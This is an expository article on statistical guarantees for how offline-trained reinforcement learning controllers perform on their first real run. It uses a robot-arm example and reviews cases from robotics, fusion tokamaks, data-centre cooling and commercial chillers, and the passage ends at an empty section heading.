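# Guaranteeing how a reinforcement learning agent will perform when it first runs in a costly or dangerous environment

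## What is a guarantee on first-run performance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and cooling systems. Sometimes a controller has to start work on equipment where it has never been run and where mistakes are expensive or dangerous. A guarantee on first-run performance is a statistical limit, established before that first run, on the chance of approving a controller that performs worse than its owner will accept.

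### The elements of reinforcement learning

An imaginary robot arm inserts parts on an assembly line. Its *state* at any moment includes the angles of its joints and the position of the part in its gripper. A *policy* is a rule that uses sensor readings to pick an *action*, such as a small movement of each motor. Each action leads to a new state and produces a *reward*, which is a single number. One attempt to insert a part is an *episode* and takes 20 decisions. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards is the *return*. The arm earns a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the part sits properly, and all other rewards are 0, so every return is either 1 or 0.

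Longer tasks usually need *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a smaller $\gamma$ puts more weight on immediate rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The arm's task has 20 steps and a single reward at the end, so it doesn't need discounting.

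The standard mathematical model of all this is the *Markov decision process*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $d_0$ of starting states, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$ and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. If something relevant escapes the sensors, say a hairline crack in the part, the process is *partially observed* and the policy has to work from incomplete information. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and it produces a given trajectory $\tau$ with probability

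$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy's *performance* is its expected return over such trajectories:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

For the arm, $J(\pi)$ is the probability that an episode succeeds. The engineer knows the factor $\pi$ exactly, because the policy is a program. The factors $d_0$ and $T$ describe the factory floor, and nobody knows them exactly. So $J(\pi)$ has a definite value even if the policy has never run there, but nobody knows what it is.

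In *online* training, the program runs its latest policy, updates it based on the result and runs it again. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that the algorithm experiments as it learns, and that these experiments can turn out badly early on, when it has little information about the environment. A bad experiment wastes some computing time in a simulator, but on a real assembly line it breaks parts and perhaps the robot arm. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of records from an earlier policy, and the new policy runs in the real environment only after training is over. *Off-policy* training also reuses old records, but it usually keeps collecting new ones.

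Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods described as offline still rely on undocumented runs in the real environment to choose their hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes before training. They also object that these methods give no reliable estimate, from offline data alone, of "initial online performance". This is their term for first-run performance, the expected return of a policy when it is first deployed, before it has learned anything in the real environment.

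Suppose now that the arm already has a controller, its *baseline policy*, which succeeds in 90% of episodes. The factory has records of 100,000 episodes run under this policy, containing two million decisions in total. Offline training on those records produces a *candidate policy*. The factory's owner will let the candidate take over only after someone has shown, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds in at least 90% of episodes.

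### The definition

"With 95% confidence" needs a precise meaning, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, supplied one. The user chooses a performance level $J_{\min}$ and an error probability $\delta$. Write $D$ for the dataset and $a$ for the entire procedure that turns it into a verdict, training included. The output $a(D)$ is either a policy or the answer "no solution found". The procedure carries the guarantee if

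$$\Pr\big[\,a(D)\ \text{is a policy and}\ J(a(D)) < J_{\min}\,\big] \le \delta.$$

For the arm, $J_{\min} = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

The usual way to satisfy this condition is to compute a *lower confidence bound*, a number $L$ that exceeds the candidate's true performance $J$ with probability at most $\delta$, and to approve the candidate when $L \ge J_{\min}$. If the candidate falls short, so that $J < J_{\min}$, it is approved only if $L \ge J_{\min} > J$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues obtain $L$ by importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the policy that generated it.

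A procedure that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the definition. The guarantee limits how often a method wrongly approves a policy but not how often it wrongly refuses one, so a method can be sound and still useless on the data at hand. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary ones before they produce an improvement.

The guarantee has to cover the search for a candidate as well as the final test. If an engineer tests two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% risk of wrong approval, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach 10%. With twenty candidates, the upper bound on that chance is 100%, so there is no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using one fifth of the trajectories to pick a single candidate and the rest to test it once. For the arm, this would mean 20,000 episodes for the search and 80,000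 for the test.

The guarantee assumes that the environment hasn't changed since the baseline policy generated the records. Thomas and colleagues warn that it becomes only approximate if the starting states, transitions or rewards drift. A worn gripper or a new parts supplier would be enough to cause such drift.

### What the 5% counts

The probability $\delta$ is taken over datasets. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), which extended the approach to other user-defined measures of bad behaviour, stresses that the dataset is the only random quantity in the guarantee. If the baseline policy produced a thousand separate sets of 100,000 episodes, and the same procedure started afresh on each, it would approve a substandard candidate in at most 50 cases on average. The real factory has one dataset and one candidate, and that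 candidate either reaches 90% or does not. Calling it "safe", in the 2015 paper's terms, expresses a belief based on the data.

In the arm example, the 90% is a proportion of episodes and the 95% is a proportion of datasets. $\delta$ does not limit how far a wrongly approved candidate falls short, so its success rate might be 89% or 60%. However, a test based on a confidence bound will usually reject a 60% candidate far more often than an 89% one.

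The share of approved policies that are bad can be much larger than $\delta$. If a training method is so poor that every candidate it produces falls just under 90%, the procedure may still approve about 50 candidates over a thousand datasets without violating its guarantee, and all 50 approvals would be wrong. The share of approvals that are correct depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, which $\delta$ does not measure.

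In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) use separate symbols for the two layers of risk. They consider a policy that will face a new task drawn from an unknown distribution, as when a manufacturer ships the same controller to factories with different friction and parts. In their certificate, $\delta$ covers the chance that the collected data are unrepresentative, and $\varepsilon$ covers the risk that the policy performs below a chosen threshold on the new task. In their toy example, an agent must take five steps without slipping, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$, where the slip probability $p$ varies by task. They ran the policy 1,000 times on each of 250 sampled tasks and certified the result at $\delta = 0.01$. More data can lower $\varepsilon$, but a valid $\varepsilon$ can't be lower than the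 share of tasks on which the policy actually falls below the threshold.

### Claims that resemble it

A point estimate is a single best guess at $J$, with no limit on how often it misleads. Suppose the arm's candidate truly succeeds in 89% of episodes, and an unbiased estimate is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An owner who requires 90% and relies on the estimate alone would wrongly approve the candidate in about 31% of datasets. A lower confidence bound at $\delta = 0.05$ subtracts about 3.3 points from the estimate, so the same candidate passes in under 2% of datasets. The bound also rejects some good candidates, and one that truly succeeds in 95% of episodes passes in only about 80% of datasets.

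Choosing among many candidates makes the problem worse, because the one with the highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error. Some methods attach a spread to their estimate, which helps. Fellows and colleagues use a collection of learned models of the environment to predict a median return and a range around it. One can check the reliability of this forecast by experiment, but it comes with no $\delta$.

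Much of reinforcement learning theory concerns how well an agent performs by the end of learning. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses to inferior actions while it learns. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes it as suited to long deployments that can tolerate occasional mistakes. A robot arm that learned online, failed in its first 1,000 episodes and then succeeded in the next 999,000 would have an average success rate of 99.9%, but its first-run performance would be close to zero. Steier gives a clinical trial and the controller of an autonomous vehicle as examples where such an average is not reassuring.

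A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is closer to what the owner needs. It ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an algorithm outputs a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one after a stated number of episodes. But those episodes may include the exploration that the owner wanted to avoid, and the guarantee compares the policy with the best possible one rather than with the owner's required success rate of 90%. If the best possible policy for the arm succeeded in 90.5% of episodes and $\varepsilon$ were one percentage point, a policy that succeeded in 89.6% would satisfy the PAC condition but not the owner's requirement.

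A bound on $J$ does not guarantee that every episode will go well. A policy with a 90% success rate gets through its first ten episodes without a failure only about 35% of the time, and a policy with a good average can still, on rare occasions, fail disastrously. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes stricter conditions for such cases. One caps the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. Others require a cost limit to hold with probability 1, either over the whole episode or at each step.

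Evidence about single episodes may also come too late for a guarantee on the first run. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that one episode exceeds its cost budget, but computes it by running the finished policy for 100 episodes and counting the violations. The paper also offers a separate certificate that needs only the dataset. This certificate audits the composition of the data, and the paper acknowledges that only running the policy reveals whether training misused good data.

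### Where to set the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed level such as 90%, which may come from a contract or from the cost of scrap. The owner knows it exactly, so it adds no uncertainty to the statistics. But if the threshold is below what the baseline policy achieves, a candidate can pass and still make the factory worse off, and if it is too high, no candidate will pass.

The baseline policy's own performance is often a more natural standard, since the owner already accepts it. The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues applies this idea to insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. They required a high probability that a new dosing policy would not worsen low blood sugar relative to the initial policy. A comparison method without this requirement often proposed policies that worsened it, even though its reward function penalised low blood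 sugar. The constrained method never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data.

That example also involves a limit on harm, which many applications keep separate from the reward. Wachi and colleagues write the most common version as a constraint $V_c^\pi \le \xi$, where $V_c^\pi$ is the expected total of a cost that accumulates over an episode in the same way as reward. For the arm, the cost could be 1 for each step on which the gripper presses too hard, with $\xi = 0.01$. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so a policy that meets this limit has at most a 1% chance of pressing too hard during an episode. Under a guarantee of the kind defined above, the probability of approving a policy that exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$.

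*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser guarantee. Its method uses records from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from the safe one, and it keeps the expected loss below a level $\alpha$ that the user sets. This expectation averages over the collected data as well as the policy's behaviour, so some datasets can lead to a policy whose expected loss is above $\alpha$, provided that others lead to policies far enough below it. An owner who will only ever have one dataset may prefer the stricter guarantee.

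For the arm, the fixed level and the baseline's performance are both 90%, and there are enough records to treat them as the same. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true mean, puts the error of an average over $n$ episodes below $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.4 percentage points for 100,000 episodes. For 100 episodes it would be nearly 14 points, too large to treat the two as the same. The calculation works for the baseline policy because that policy produced the episodes, but it can't be applied directly to the candidate, which produced none of them.

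## Which machines need one, and why?

A guarantee in advance is worth most where one bad episode is expensive and trials are scarce. The robot arm in the example could run the candidate a few hundred times while someone counts the failures, and for some machines such a test is the right choice instead of computing a bound. Engineers have already put learned controllers in charge of robot arms, fusion devices, data-centre cooling and the chillers of commercial buildings. These machines differ widely in how expensive a bad episode is and how many trials they allow.

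### Robot arms

When a robot arm drops a cube on a table, it usually loses less than a minute. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a seven-jointed arm practise eight tasks with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. The tasks form four reversible pairs, such as putting a cube into the bowl and taking it out again, so one episode can start where another ended without anyone tidying the table. In one run the arm completed 456 episodes in six hours, or one every 47 seconds.

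Its baseline policy was a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned this network on 50 human demonstrations of each task, after which it succeeded in 55% of attempts. They then froze it and trained a much smaller *residual policy* to correct its movements. The corrected action is

$$a = \mathrm{clip}\big(a_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta a\big),$$

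where $\Delta a$ is the correction, $\alpha$ limits its size and "clip" keeps the result within the permitted range. The correction starts at zero, so at first the arm behaves exactly like the baseline. As training goes on, a learned value function predicts the return with and without the correction, and the arm uses the correction only if the predicted gain exceeds a threshold.

First-run performance is easy to state for such a system because it equals the baseline's 55%. The design doesn't guarantee performance in later episodes, because the value function that decides when to fall back on the baseline learns from limited data and can be wrong. It worked well enough in the experiments, where average success, as judged by people, rose to 71.9% over five training runs. A version without the value check improved much less.

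A person had to step in 30 times during the six-hour run. In 21 cases the arm had dropped an object in an awkward pose, in seven it had left objects hard to separate, and in two an object had ended up out of reach. Fang and colleagues list no damage to the arm. A commercial AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored each attempt from before-and-after photographs, so people didn't have to. In a preliminary test, its judgments matched human labels on all 100 pairs of photographs.

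A long task can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the whole task succeeds with probability of roughly $\prod_i p_i$, so three steps at 90% each give about 73%. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, therefore confined practice to the steps that often failed. They too kept the baseline frozen, and they trained a separate residual policy for each of those steps. In one task, which was to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another, 29 minutes of practice on the insertion raised success on the complete task from 50% to 95%. That is a rise from 10 to 19 successes in 20 test episodes, and 19 out of 20 is still compatible with a true rate below 80%.

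After 17 minutes of practice at closing its grippers with the same method, a two-armed robot sorted 82% of its LEGO bricks before the deadline, up from 54%. Putting two earbuds into their charging case was harder. Success quadrupled, but a person had to pull the earbuds out after each successful insertion and check the automatic success labels, because an earbud resting on the case looks much like one in its slot. The paper's headline figure for this robot, a rise from 32% to 61%, matches the average of the earbud success rate and the share of LEGO bricks sorted, so it isn't purely a rate of completed tasks.

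Su and colleagues gave three rival training methods the same amount of robot time. One of them, EXPO-FT, modifies the baseline network itself and ended up performing worse than the baseline, occasionally failing at steps that used to work, such as unplugging the cable. (The comparison left out the human corrections that EXPO-FT's designers normally use.) In a tabletop task, such a result wastes some practice time and the old network is still on disk, but a guarantee has to make it rare on equipment that a bad policy can wreck.

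To save time, the team restarted each earbud insertion from nearly the same position. A residual policy could therefore succeed in practice with corrections that suited this position, but fail when the earlier steps of the real task left the case at a different angle. To deal with this, Su and colleagues periodically trained fresh networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures. Success on the complete task fell when they omitted the retraining.

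Failure is more serious for walking robots because they can fall. Fang and colleagues cite Robot-Trains-Robot, in which a second robot supports a humanoid during training, resets it and supplies its rewards. The humanoid can still learn by trial and error, but only with this extra hardware to make its errors less serious.

### Fusion devices

A *tokamak* uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas that can be hotter than the core of the sun. An episode is one pulse, in which operators ramp up the current in the plasma, hold it steady and ramp it down again. Small disturbances can grow within milliseconds and end the reaction. A research device can lose a pulse this way and carry on, but *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) describes the risk as intolerable at high plasma current and stored energy. Operators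 reduce the danger by ramping the current down, but doing so typically pushes the plasma closer to several kinds of instability. Shutting down is therefore a less reliable fallback than it would be on an assembly line, because it can cause the failure it is meant to prevent.

Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have built a common software framework for learned plasma controllers, called PACMAN ("Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning"). They tested it at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The laboratory announced the framework in September 2026, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) had already described five of the experiments in November 2025.

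Only one of the five used a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The others used machine learning to predict or detect what the plasma was doing and left the choice of action to more conventional control methods. The reinforcement learning controller had to keep the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic field's pressure on target and create *internal transport barriers*, regions in the plasma that heat crosses slowly. Its designers trained it in RAPTOR, a plasma simulator. On the real machine, it received profiles of the plasma's temperature and magnetic field, and every 50 milliseconds it set the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma.

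The controller's outputs completely determined these heating commands, within fixed limits that protect the machine. The paper shows measurements from one real pulse, number 204975, and leaves the detailed results to a separate publication. One pulse can show that the controller works on the real device, but not how often it would fail.

PACMAN's safeguards are engineering rules that apply to every controller in the framework:

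- It checks incoming measurements for obvious errors, such as a temperature that isn't above zero or a reading that is too old. If an essential measurement fails the check, the controller that needs it issues no command.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, neither command goes out, and the operators receive a warning.
- A last step cuts every command back to fixed minimum and maximum values before it reaches the hardware.

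The first two rules treat doing nothing as the safe choice. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* acknowledges that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and it suggests a programmed shutdown as a future default. Since ramp-downs carry their own risk, that default would also need evidence that it is safe. All three rules apply to single commands, so a policy can keep every heater within its limits and still steer the plasma into an instability. The framework does not quantify the probability of this.

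Other fusion controllers have relied on records of past experiments instead of a physics simulator. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported on one that learned from such records to avoid *tearing modes*, instabilities in which the plasma's magnetic field lines tear, and then ran on a real tokamak. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) describes the first reinforcement learning controller to run at DIII-D under the baseline operating conditions for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. One attraction of records is speed, because reinforcement learning needs a great many simulated episodes and the most detailed plasma simulations take days or months to run (gHale, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, 2026).

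Research tokamaks also allow more trial and error than you might expect of such expensive machines. In gHale's report, Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's two lead authors, recalls that building the framework and installing the first model took months, but installing the second took only a couple of days. Rothstein adds that a team that can install a model in one week can retrain it and install a new version the next. A commercial power plant would allow much less trial and error, because it would run at high current, where a failed pulse can do real damage, and its owner would be selling electricity rather than collecting data.

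### Data-centre cooling

A data centre's servers turn electricity into heat, and air-cooling units on the server floor remove it. Too little cooling slows the servers down or damages them, and too much wastes power. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooling takes about 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy, so a better controller could save money. But the saving can be small compared with the damage a bad controller could do. In one of the server rooms studied, the servers drew about 550 kilowatts and the air-cooling units about 25, so cutting the cooling power by a fifth would save five kilowatts, less than 1% of the room's consumption. To get that saving, the owner has to let a controller that has never run there manage the temperature of a room full of working computers.

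Google allowed some experimentation on a live server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, varied the fan speeds and water valves at random for three hours. They kept each control within a range based on past operation and limited how far it could move in each 30-second step. They fitted a linear model to the results to predict temperatures and air pressures. Every 30 seconds, the controller used this model to plan ahead and carried out only the first step of the plan.

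For comparison, they fitted the same kind of model to a week of ordinary operating logs, 56 times as much data as the three hours of cautious experiments had provided. Under comparable conditions, the resulting controller cost about 7% more to run than the one based on the experiments. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their logs contained little information about what would happen if someone changed the settings.

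Lazic and colleagues also compared their controller with the existing *PID controllers*, a common industrial type that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The new controller's average cost was 6% lower with the same temperature target, and about 9% lower when it regulated the air in front of the servers directly. It cost more than the PID controllers when the server load was light and the incoming water was cold. Each version ran for only about a day, and Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the savings precisely would take longer experiments.

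Meta moved the experimentation into a simulator, which *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes as a physics model that includes the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Starting from conditions that sensors recorded in the real building, the training algorithm tries different airflow settings and updates the policy with those that earn the best reward. The simulator can also produce conditions missing from the records, such as unusual weather. In 2021 the policy began setting the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions. Over the next couple of years, it reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification, but gives no results from any test before the policy took control.

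Zhan and colleagues did not use a simulator, arguing that a faithful one is very hard to build for a server room and that even a carefully calibrated one differs from the real room. They trained on logs alone, using 20 months from one room of a commercial data centre in China and 15 months from another. The logs had one record every five minutes, giving about 180,000 and 140,000 records, each with over 100 measurements and settings. Before switching a policy on, they estimated its performance from the logs and inspected its commands "open-loop", without letting them act on the equipment. They used these checks to choose the best model and reported no lower confidence bound from them.

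As a further precaution, the data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, while PID controllers ran the rest. In the paper's earliest comparison, on 7 May 2024, the policy ran those units for six and a half hours. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 18% lower than under PID control in one room and 14% lower in the other. The operator later let the policy control six units and then all of them, and with full control in the autumn the reductions reached 21% and 20%.

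Zhan and colleagues saw no violation of the temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation. If a single policy had run throughout and violations occurred independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours would be $e^{-2000\lambda}$, which falls below 5% only when $\lambda$ exceeds about one violation per 670 hours. So with 95% confidence, the record rules out only rates above roughly one violation a month, while Zhan and colleagues write that production data centres tolerate none. The record also did not yet exist when someone had to decide whether to allow the first run.

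Other methods would have done worse. The operator would not accept experiments with unproven controllers, so the team built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the other methods saved energy by letting the air get hotter than the limit. One was CQL, a widely used offline algorithm whose main purpose is to avoid overestimating actions that the data don't cover, so cautious training was not enough by itself to make the first run safe.

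*Shadow mode* is another way to check a controller before it takes over. The new policy receives live measurements and computes commands, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes this as the third of four stages, after a simulator and a physical testbed and before a gradual handover. Operators can see whether the commands look sensible in the states the old controller produces, but not how the plant would respond to them or how the policy would behave in the new states that followed. Performance depends on both, so *LC-Opt* overstates what shadow mode can do when it describes it as a way to verify performance without any risk.

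Data from live plants are still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

### Chillers in commercial buildings

Large commercial buildings use chiller plants to produce cold water for air conditioning. A bad policy wastes energy, makes the occupants uncomfortable or breaks the equipment's operating limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, ran at two sites. The learned controllers saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. The paper lists evaluation, learning from offline data and keeping within constraints among the main difficulties.

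The plant's usual controller follows fixed rules for switching chillers on and off and setting their targets. The new controller's reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Each test ran for about three months in the "shoulder season", the mild period between summer and winter, so the survey treats the results as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

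Three months contain about 26,000 five-minute decisions, but all of them are made in mild weather. A policy that saves 13% in spring might do worse in a July heatwave, when the chillers run near capacity and mistakes matter more. To test a policy directly over a full year, the owner would have to wait a year for each episode.

The survey counts Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning only if a public primary source shows that a learned policy, rather than predictive control, ran the cooling. Lazic and colleagues call their planner reinforcement learning, but it is also a predictive controller, so the label depends on the definition. Whichever label applies, an owner would need the same assurance about the planner's first run.

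### What took the place of a guarantee

Trial and error on the real machine was practical in more places than the usual warnings suggest. It worked on robot arms on a table, on a Google server floor for three hours, and on a research tokamak between pulses. In the first two cases, engineers kept the learner's actions within narrow limits, and a single mistake had minor consequences. Short episodes also helped. At 47 seconds an episode, Fang and colleagues' robot arm could complete 100 trials in about 80 minutes, whereas 100 year-long trials on a chiller plant would take a century.

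Where trials cost more, engineers relied on other protections. None of the fully described deployments, from the two robot projects to PACMAN, Meta and the two server-floor studies, came with a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance before its first run. The protections they used instead guard against different things:

| Protection | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the baseline policy | Fang and colleagues | Whether the system notices in time that the new policy is worse |
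| Fixed limits on commands | PACMAN, Lazic and colleagues | Whether a series of permitted commands leads to a bad result |
| Training in a simulator | Meta, PACMAN's reinforcement learning controller | Whether the real machine responds as the simulator does |
| Control of only part of the plant | Zhan and colleagues | How the policy performs when it controls everything |

When the new policy ran four units and PID control ran the rest, the old controllers could make up for some of the policy's mistakes, which limited the damage a bad policy could do. For the same reason, good results with four units could not prove that the policy would cope with 11. The operator therefore took a new risk at each expansion, although a smaller one than handing over the whole room on the first day.

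By these measures, the tabletop arm needs a statistical guarantee least. A high-current fusion plant would need one badly, but there is little to base it on because no such plant has run yet. Data-centre cooling is the most promising case because failures are expensive, operators restrict trials, and the logs go back many months. However, conventional controllers produced those logs, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the data cover only a narrow range of conditions and actions.

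## Why can past data mislead about a new policy?

The factory's two million recorded decisions show what happened when the baseline policy ran the robot arm. The candidate policy will make different decisions, and its performance depends on their results. An estimate based on the old records can be wrong for several reasons, and collecting more records of the same kind fixes only some of these problems.

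### Actions that nobody tried

Suppose the baseline policy always pushes a part into its socket with a force of 5 newtons, and the candidate pushes with 8. The extra force might seat parts that 5 newtons doesn't and raise success to 97%, or it might crack the housings and cut success to 40%. Both possibilities fit the records equally well because no recorded episode contains an 8-newton push, and even a million more episodes at 5 newtons wouldn't help distinguish them.

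*Coverage* is the extent to which the offline data contain the states and actions that the candidate would produce. Industrial data tend to have little coverage. According to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), most industrial controllers are deterministic, so they always give the same command in the same situation. If the candidate would have given a different command, the recorded episode gets an importance weight of zero and adds nothing to the estimate. The survey notes that refinements of importance sampling can reduce its variance but don't solve this problem. More varied data would help, but according to *NeoRL*, a benchmark built around realistic datasets, safety rules often forbid running a highly exploratory policy just to collect them.

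Small departures from the recorded data add up over an episode. If the candidate takes an unrecorded action in 5% of its decisions, only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its 20-step episodes stay entirely within the records. After an unrecorded action, the arm may be in a position that the baseline never reached, so the records have no examples of the later decisions either.

### Actions that look better than they are

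Many algorithms learn a *Q-function*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. A neural network trained to predict it will output a number for any action, even one that isn't in the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors on such actions can lead to severe overestimation.

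Suppose the arm has ten untried grip settings that would each succeed 80% of the time. The network's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 95% on average. Training selects the action with the highest estimate, so it will usually replace a grip that succeeds 90% of the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time, and predict an improvement. In online training, the arm would try the new grip and drop some parts, and the estimate would fall, but offline training has no such correction.

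The error also spreads to earlier decisions. The usual training target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next recorded state. This is *bootstrapping*, in which one estimate serves as the target for another. An overestimate at the fifteenth decision raises the target for the fourteenth, and so on back to the start.

The common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one. Some algorithms imitate the better actions in the recorded data, some penalise departures from the old policy, and some allow only actions that the old policy sometimes takes. Han and colleagues point out that a constraint that is too tight prevents improvement, while one that is too loose brings the overestimation back. Their algorithm adjusts the constraint during training. If an engineer sets it by hand instead, the obvious way to find a good value is to run a few versions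 on the real machine.

### Small errors over a long episode

One can also learn a model of the environment from the records and run the candidate policy in it. Each prediction then becomes the input for the next, so errors can add up. If a model of a server room is wrong by 0.01°C in every five-minute step, always in the same direction, it will be wrong by almost 3°C after a day.

Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, measured this effect in *video world models*, networks that generate the images a robot's cameras would show if it carried out given actions. The policy acts inside the generated video, and another model judges whether it succeeded. In the CALVIN benchmark, a simulated robot has to complete five tasks in a row. This is the share of runs in which it got at least that far, with two estimates:

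| Tasks completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82% | 76% |
| Ctrl-World, a video world model | 96% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| RoboFQE | 95% | 82% | 69% | 61% | 54% |

The world model was accurate on the first task but badly wrong by the third. RoboFQE uses *fitted Q-evaluation* instead of generating video. It trains a Q-function for the candidate policy with targets like the one above, taking $s'$ from the data and the next action from the candidate. The estimated performance is the average Q-value at the recorded starting points. These estimates also drifted, which Deng and colleagues attribute to limited coverage, since few records show the situations in which the later tasks begin.

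A similar pattern appears on LIBERO, a benchmark of separate simulated tasks. The most accurate world model was off by about 8% on tasks of up to 300 steps and by 54% on tasks of up to 520, while RoboFQE stayed below 6%. Part of that jump comes from discounting the returns at $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes a success after hundreds of steps count for very little. On the longest tasks the policy succeeded 43% of the time, yet its true return was only 0.029. The world model's absolute error was slightly smaller there than on the shortest tasks. The returns on CALVIN were not discounted, so those results are better evidence that errors compound.

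### Causes missing from the logs

Even data with excellent coverage can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose 10% of the parts have a hairline crack that the sensors can't detect. A worker beside the arm hears these parts creak and switches the arm to a gentler push. The log records the push but not the creak. Normal pushes on sound parts succeed 95% of the time and gentle pushes on cracked parts 45%, so the average is again 90%.

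The log can overstate the success rate of a candidate that always pushes normally. About 90,000 normal pushes in the log succeeded 95% of the time, which is well above the owner's threshold, but all of them were on sound parts. If a normal push succeeds on only 10% of cracked parts, the candidate's true success rate is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 86.5\%$. A larger log would only make the owner more confident in the incorrect 95% figure.

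A policy can also lack information when no human is involved. Deng and colleagues explain that fitted Q-evaluation works only if the policy's input is enough to predict its future return. Otherwise, two situations with different expected returns can look identical and get the same estimate. In *NeoRL-2*, a successor to *NeoRL*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) list delayed effects and outside influences that can't be controlled among the difficulties they met in practice. If chilled water takes 20 minutes to reach a server room, the temperature just after a valve opens reflects an earlier setting.

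Adding the recent valve settings to the policy's input would deal with the delay. Dealing with the creak requires either recording it with a microphone or running experiments in which a computer picks the force at random, so that no unrecorded cause can influence the choice. The three hours of data that Lazic and colleagues collected with random fan and valve settings had this advantage over ordinary logs, as well as better coverage.

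### An environment that has changed

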